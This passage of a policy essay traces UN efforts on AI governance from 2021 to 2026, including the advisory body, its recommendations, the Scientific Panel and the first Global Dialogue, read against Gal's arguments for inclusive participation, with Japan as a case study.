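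Gal had written about similar themes in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics* (Gal, 2019), a handbook chapter that compares how far people in China, Japan and South Korea treat AI and robots as tools or as partners. In a summary of the same title, Heath (2020) reports that Gal placed Japan nearest to "partner" and the other two countries nearer to "tool", although popular culture in all three also depicts robots as companions.

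Gal saw two opposite risks for Japan. The first was isolation, which she illustrated with the "Galápagos syndrome", named after the islands where species evolved apart from the rest of the world. As she told it, Japan had rushed to build its own third-generation mobile network, but other countries then settled on a different standard. Japanese phones became hard to sell abroad, and foreign phones did not work properly in Japan. She thought Japan had learned from this and was seeking international agreement on AI early.

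The other risk was that Japan would align too closely with a mostly Western consensus and marginalise its own heritage. Gal saw signs of this. In its principles for human-centric AI, the government warned against overreliance on the technology and a loss of human dignity, and Takehiro Ohya, a professor at Keio University, had described such positions as an effort to align with Western ideas. Gal thought Japan's balance was viable for the time being, but that foreign criticism of AI companions might upset it.

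Japan's case supports Gal's view that countries with different attitudes to AI can agree on international principles. It is weaker support for her claim about wider participation, because Japan was a rich country that already belonged to the groups that wrote the early rules, including the OECD, the G7 and the G20, and never had to seek entry on other countries' terms. The agreement may also have been easy because its principles on transparency and fairness did not require Japan to give up unusual practices such as Shibuya's granting of residency to a chatbot.

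The phone market is even an argument for common standards, since Japan suffered from going its own way. Gal could answer that phones have to connect to a network, whereas countries can hold different views on robot companions without any technical failure. The distinction is fair, but it limits her case for decentralisation to questions where countries can differ without making their systems incompatible.

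Japan continued to work through groups of this kind after 2021. Tech Policy Press' *Minding the AI Power Gap* describes the Hiroshima AI Process as a G7 initiative that issued a policy framework for AI. At a discussion in June 2025, recorded in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025), a former Japanese official traced the path from the OECD's principles to the Hiroshima process, and an OECD representative said that GPAI had merged with the OECD. Gal did not offer an example that would better test her argument, such as a country with little AI industry that joined late and still managed to change the rules.

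## What became of the UN proposals, 2021 to 2026

The advisory body that Gal helped prepare first met more than three years after it was proposed. In March 2021, when she publicly argued for inclusive governance, the Envoy's office, under an acting head, was still consulting on the body. Amandeep Singh Gill took over as envoy in July 2022, and Guterres formed the body in October 2023. Its members made seven recommendations, and the General Assembly acted on two of them in August 2025.

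### Forming the advisory body

The UN does not seem to have explained the delay publicly, but the dates and finances suggest some reasons. The Envoy's office had no permanent head in March 2021, and Gill did not start until sixteen months later. Guterres had also given the body no budget in the Roadmap. When the UN eventually called for experts, in *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, it asked outside contributors to support the body's operations and its secretariat in the Envoy's office.

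Political interest had grown by then. The advisory body's members later observed that governments' AI initiatives had accelerated sharply since 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and other large language models. This probably helps explain why the UN acted in 2023, but not why it had failed to act in 2021.

Gill's office opened nominations in August 2023 and allowed three weeks. In a letter to Gill headed *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, 28 civil society organisations objected (Global Partners Digital, Access Now and colleagues, 2023). They argued that groups need more than three weeks to agree on joint candidates, because they have to appoint a committee, collect names and review them, but that this process helps people whom institutions usually overlook. They asked Gill to extend the deadline by six weeks, publish the selection criteria and make the list of nominees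 public. They also noted that Guterres had listed civil society groups as members in the Roadmap, whereas the wording in the call for nominations was only that civil society "may" be included.

No source found shows that Gill's office extended the deadline or published its criteria. The selection did include people from civil society. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* reports that the organisation chose 39 members from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, although a UN slide presentation gives just over 1,800 nominees, from 128 countries. Wendell Wallach had wanted stakeholder groups to elect their representatives, but they could only nominate candidates.

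The task had also changed. Hochschild had wanted a body to connect existing initiatives, but the new members had twelve months to study AI governance and recommend what others should set up.

### What the members recommended

The members published *Governing AI for Humanity* on 19 September 2024, after consultations that included 18 sessions with more than 500 experts and over 250 written submissions. They found gaps in representation, coordination and implementation, similar to the three Guterres had described in the Roadmap four years earlier. The table lists their recommendations and the status of each as of December 2026.

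| Recommendation | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An international scientific panel | The General Assembly created it in August 2025 |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | The General Assembly created a yearly one |
| An exchange for AI standards | Not in the Assembly's 2025 resolution |
| A network for developing capacity | More than 20 countries have agreed to contribute to a UN-supported network |
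| A global fund for AI | No source found shows that it exists |
| A global framework for AI data | Not in the Assembly's 2025 resolution |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | The renamed Envoy's office lists both new bodies among its work, but no source found shows a separate AI office |

The standards exchange would have come closest to reviving the call for audits in the Panel's recommendation 3C. The members counted 117 published AI standards by June 2024, up from three in 2018, but found no agreed definitions of basic terms such as fairness and transparency. The exchange would have kept a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems. The register would have helped auditors, but it would not have required developers to submit to audits.

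The members acknowledged this weakness, writing that compliance "often rests on voluntarism". Some of those they consulted wanted a new institution with "muscle and teeth". Others replied that monitoring and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for them. The members decided not to recommend an international AI agency for the time being.

Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) is fairly positive about the advisory body's work, although the organisation had complained about how that work began. It had worked closely with the advisory body's members and saw their work as a possible opening for the UN to lead on coordination.

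### How many countries were missing

The members also counted how many of the UN's 193 member states were party to seven AI initiatives outside the UN. These were the OECD's AI principles and the G20's, both from 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, GPAI's 2022 declaration, a G7 ministers' statement of 2023, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. According to the United Nations, seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 68 were party to some, and 118 to none.

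The 118 countries included 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in the Latin American and Caribbean group. Only one of the 23 in the Eastern European group was included, and none of the 29 in the Western group.

This count is good evidence for Gal's claim that most developing countries were absent. Five of the seven texts date from after her 2021 talk, so the pattern she described continued for at least three more years. The count is weaker evidence that anyone shut those countries out, because it does not distinguish governments that were not invited from those that had no staff to send or did not want to join.

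The members noted that the OECD principles and the Council of Europe convention were open to later supporters, but doubted that enough countries would join quickly enough. This fits Gal's complaint about late admission fairly well.

The figure of seven countries is less informative than it seems, because one of the initiatives was the G7's own statement and no country outside the G7 could have been party to all seven. The figure of 118 countries does not have this problem, but it gives a small island state the same weight as India. India, China, Brazil and Indonesia all belong to the G20, so the 61 per cent of countries left out had well below 61 per cent of the world's people.

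The method also understates the problem in one respect, because a country that signed a finished text counts as much as one that helped write it. It excludes by design UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, which came from bodies where almost every country has a vote. Gal's complaint is therefore well supported for the influential forums outside the UN, but not for international work on AI as a whole.

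### The General Assembly creates two bodies

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital technology, on 22 September 2024, three days after the advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. They agreed in the compact to create a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on AI governance. Diplomats must have negotiated most of the text before the final report appeared, so the advisory body probably had more influence through its interim report of December 2023.

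The Assembly settled the details eleven months later, when it adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the membership of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI at 40 people, who serve as individuals for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot join. The panel has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members' main task is to write an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can assess what is known about AI but not tell governments which rules to adopt.

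The Assembly also answered one of the demands from the 2023 letter by requiring a published call for candidates, based on stated criteria.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments and other stakeholders, held alongside existing UN events. Its topics include safe AI, capacity, human rights, human oversight and how to make different countries' rules compatible. The co-chairs write a summary, but participants do not negotiate a binding text. The advisory body had wanted two meetings a year. It had also wanted a place for governments to share reports of serious AI incidents, which the resolution does not mention.

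Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. This leaves autonomous weapons, which Guterres had wanted to ban, outside their remit.

The United States did not force a vote on the resolution, although it forced one that same morning on a text about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, said that the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not dropped its demand for more help with capacity.

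By February 2026 the American position was openly hostile. Guterres chose his 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the list, which the Assembly approved on 12 February by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine explained that it supported the Scientific Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

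### The Scientific Panel's first report

The Scientific Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after about three months of work. The panel's co-chairs were Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas of study, including the science of AI, the economy, security, human rights and child safety. The members stressed that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. Bengio added that science could not yet guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm.

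Some of the Scientific Panel's findings bear directly on Gal's subject. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel estimated the United States had roughly 75 per cent of the computing power among the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had 15 per cent. The panel attributed the divide between countries to differences in their capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as in access to the finished technology. It also found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lagged behind.

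The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, as their mandate required, and argued that recommendations would politicise the evidence. A small ministry therefore gets a free and fairly authoritative account of the technology but still has to choose its own rules.

The Scientific Panel has since begun to publish shorter briefs. In its brief on capacity, described in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* on 20 November 2026, the Panel advises against treating the most advanced models as the only route, since narrower tools have already brought documented benefits in health and farming. It also reports that models perform much worse in many under-represented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. A test result in English may be of little use to a regulator in a country where these languages are spoken. The Panel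 suggests building tests with native speakers.

### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts the figures at more than 4,200 people and nearly 170 states. By either count, about 25 to 30 member states were absent, although Tanner and colleagues describe all 193 as being at the table.

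Six months of consultations beforehand had drawn over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

The statements also differed on human rights. Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, writing for EJIL: Talk!, found no reference to them in the statements of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan. The EU, Australia and Uruguay did mention them. The split was not simply between North and South, and Eileen Donahoe's 2021 suggestion that human rights could serve as common ground now looks optimistic. The three writers saw more promise in wider access to AI, which came up throughout the statements.

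The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw agreement emerging on four points: AI's promise for development; the need for sustained investment to close divides between countries; respect for human rights, especially for children; and the need for international cooperation. These points are broad enough for almost any government to accept. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

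In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij argues that the inclusivity that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes it harder to agree on substance. Gal had called this kind of view a misconception. The Geneva meeting does not support her position, because participants agreed on general aims and postponed the hard choices, though one meeting cannot settle the matter.

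### The Roadmap's three gaps in 2026

Participation has improved most. At least 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva, more than twice the 75 that were party to at least one of the seven initiatives outside the UN. Guterres argued that the Scientific Panel would let all states take part "on an equal footing", as Newsday reported. But participants in the Dialogue cannot make rules for anyone, and the EU and the groups of rich countries still write the more influential texts. The resolution also leaves travel support for delegates from developing countries to voluntary contributions.

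Coordination is harder to judge. The advisory body's members included a survey of existing initiatives and standards in their 2024 report, and expected it to be out of date within months. The survey resembles the map that Hochschild's office was planning in 2020, though no source found connects the two. Governments can now compare their approaches regularly at the Dialogue, but it has no authority over other forums, and the number of these keeps growing. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries issued a joint statement on AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Even within the UN system, ITU launched a separate commission of about 44 heads of state, agency chiefs and company executives.

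The least progress has been on capacity, mainly for lack of money. According to the United Nations, none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters able to train big AI models was in a developing country. The advisory body's members estimated that a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power, data and testing tools would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind. The upper estimate was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023, so the sum was not unrealistic in itself.

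Money for the AI fund would be hard to raise. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which supports the Sustainable Development Goals as a whole, received $57.7 million in 2023, and companies had given it only $83,155 since 2017. The Assembly did not create the AI fund in its 2025 resolution and told Guterres to support both new bodies from existing resources.

Other schemes cover part of the need. In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Guterres said that more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute to a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building (Karim 2026, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*). Karim gives no amounts. UNDP is working with the African Development Bank on an "AI 10 Billion Initiative", launched in Nairobi in February 2026 (UNDP 2026). The initiative is separate from the fund the advisory body proposed and covers only Africa.

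### Overreach and independence

The United States called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and warned the UN not to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Spain's representative replied, as most of the UN's supporters do, that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways no state can govern alone. The objection about regulation is weak for now, because the Scientific Panel cannot recommend rules and the Dialogue cannot adopt them. The United States has a better point about competence, because the UN has few technical staff and relies on outside experts.

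That reliance has led to a different complaint. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the Scientific Panel had close ties to donors who had financed two of the AI companies it assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The General Assembly had required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and to keep doing so once appointed. But it did not require anyone to publish the disclosures, and it did not say what should happen when a member has a conflict. Outsiders can hardly judge how much a member's ties matter without seeing the disclosures. Ties to a funder do not make a member's science wrong, and a panel without any such ties might lack people who know the most advanced systems.

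Guterres has defended the Scientific Panel's work as "independent science, drawn from every region, and available to every government". The United Kingdom, which voted for the members, urged them to agree on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, and to make those procedures public. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, warned in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

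### The review in 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because the Assembly has asked them to hold talks between governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The results will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the Assembly may decide whether either the Dialogue or the Scientific Panel continues. Participants in a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more meeting, while the Panel members' terms run to February 2029.

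Guterres will no longer be Secretary-General by then. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, consider the choice of his successor critical for AI governance. The next Secretary-General will inherit an agenda that has depended heavily on Guterres, who has backed it since 2018.
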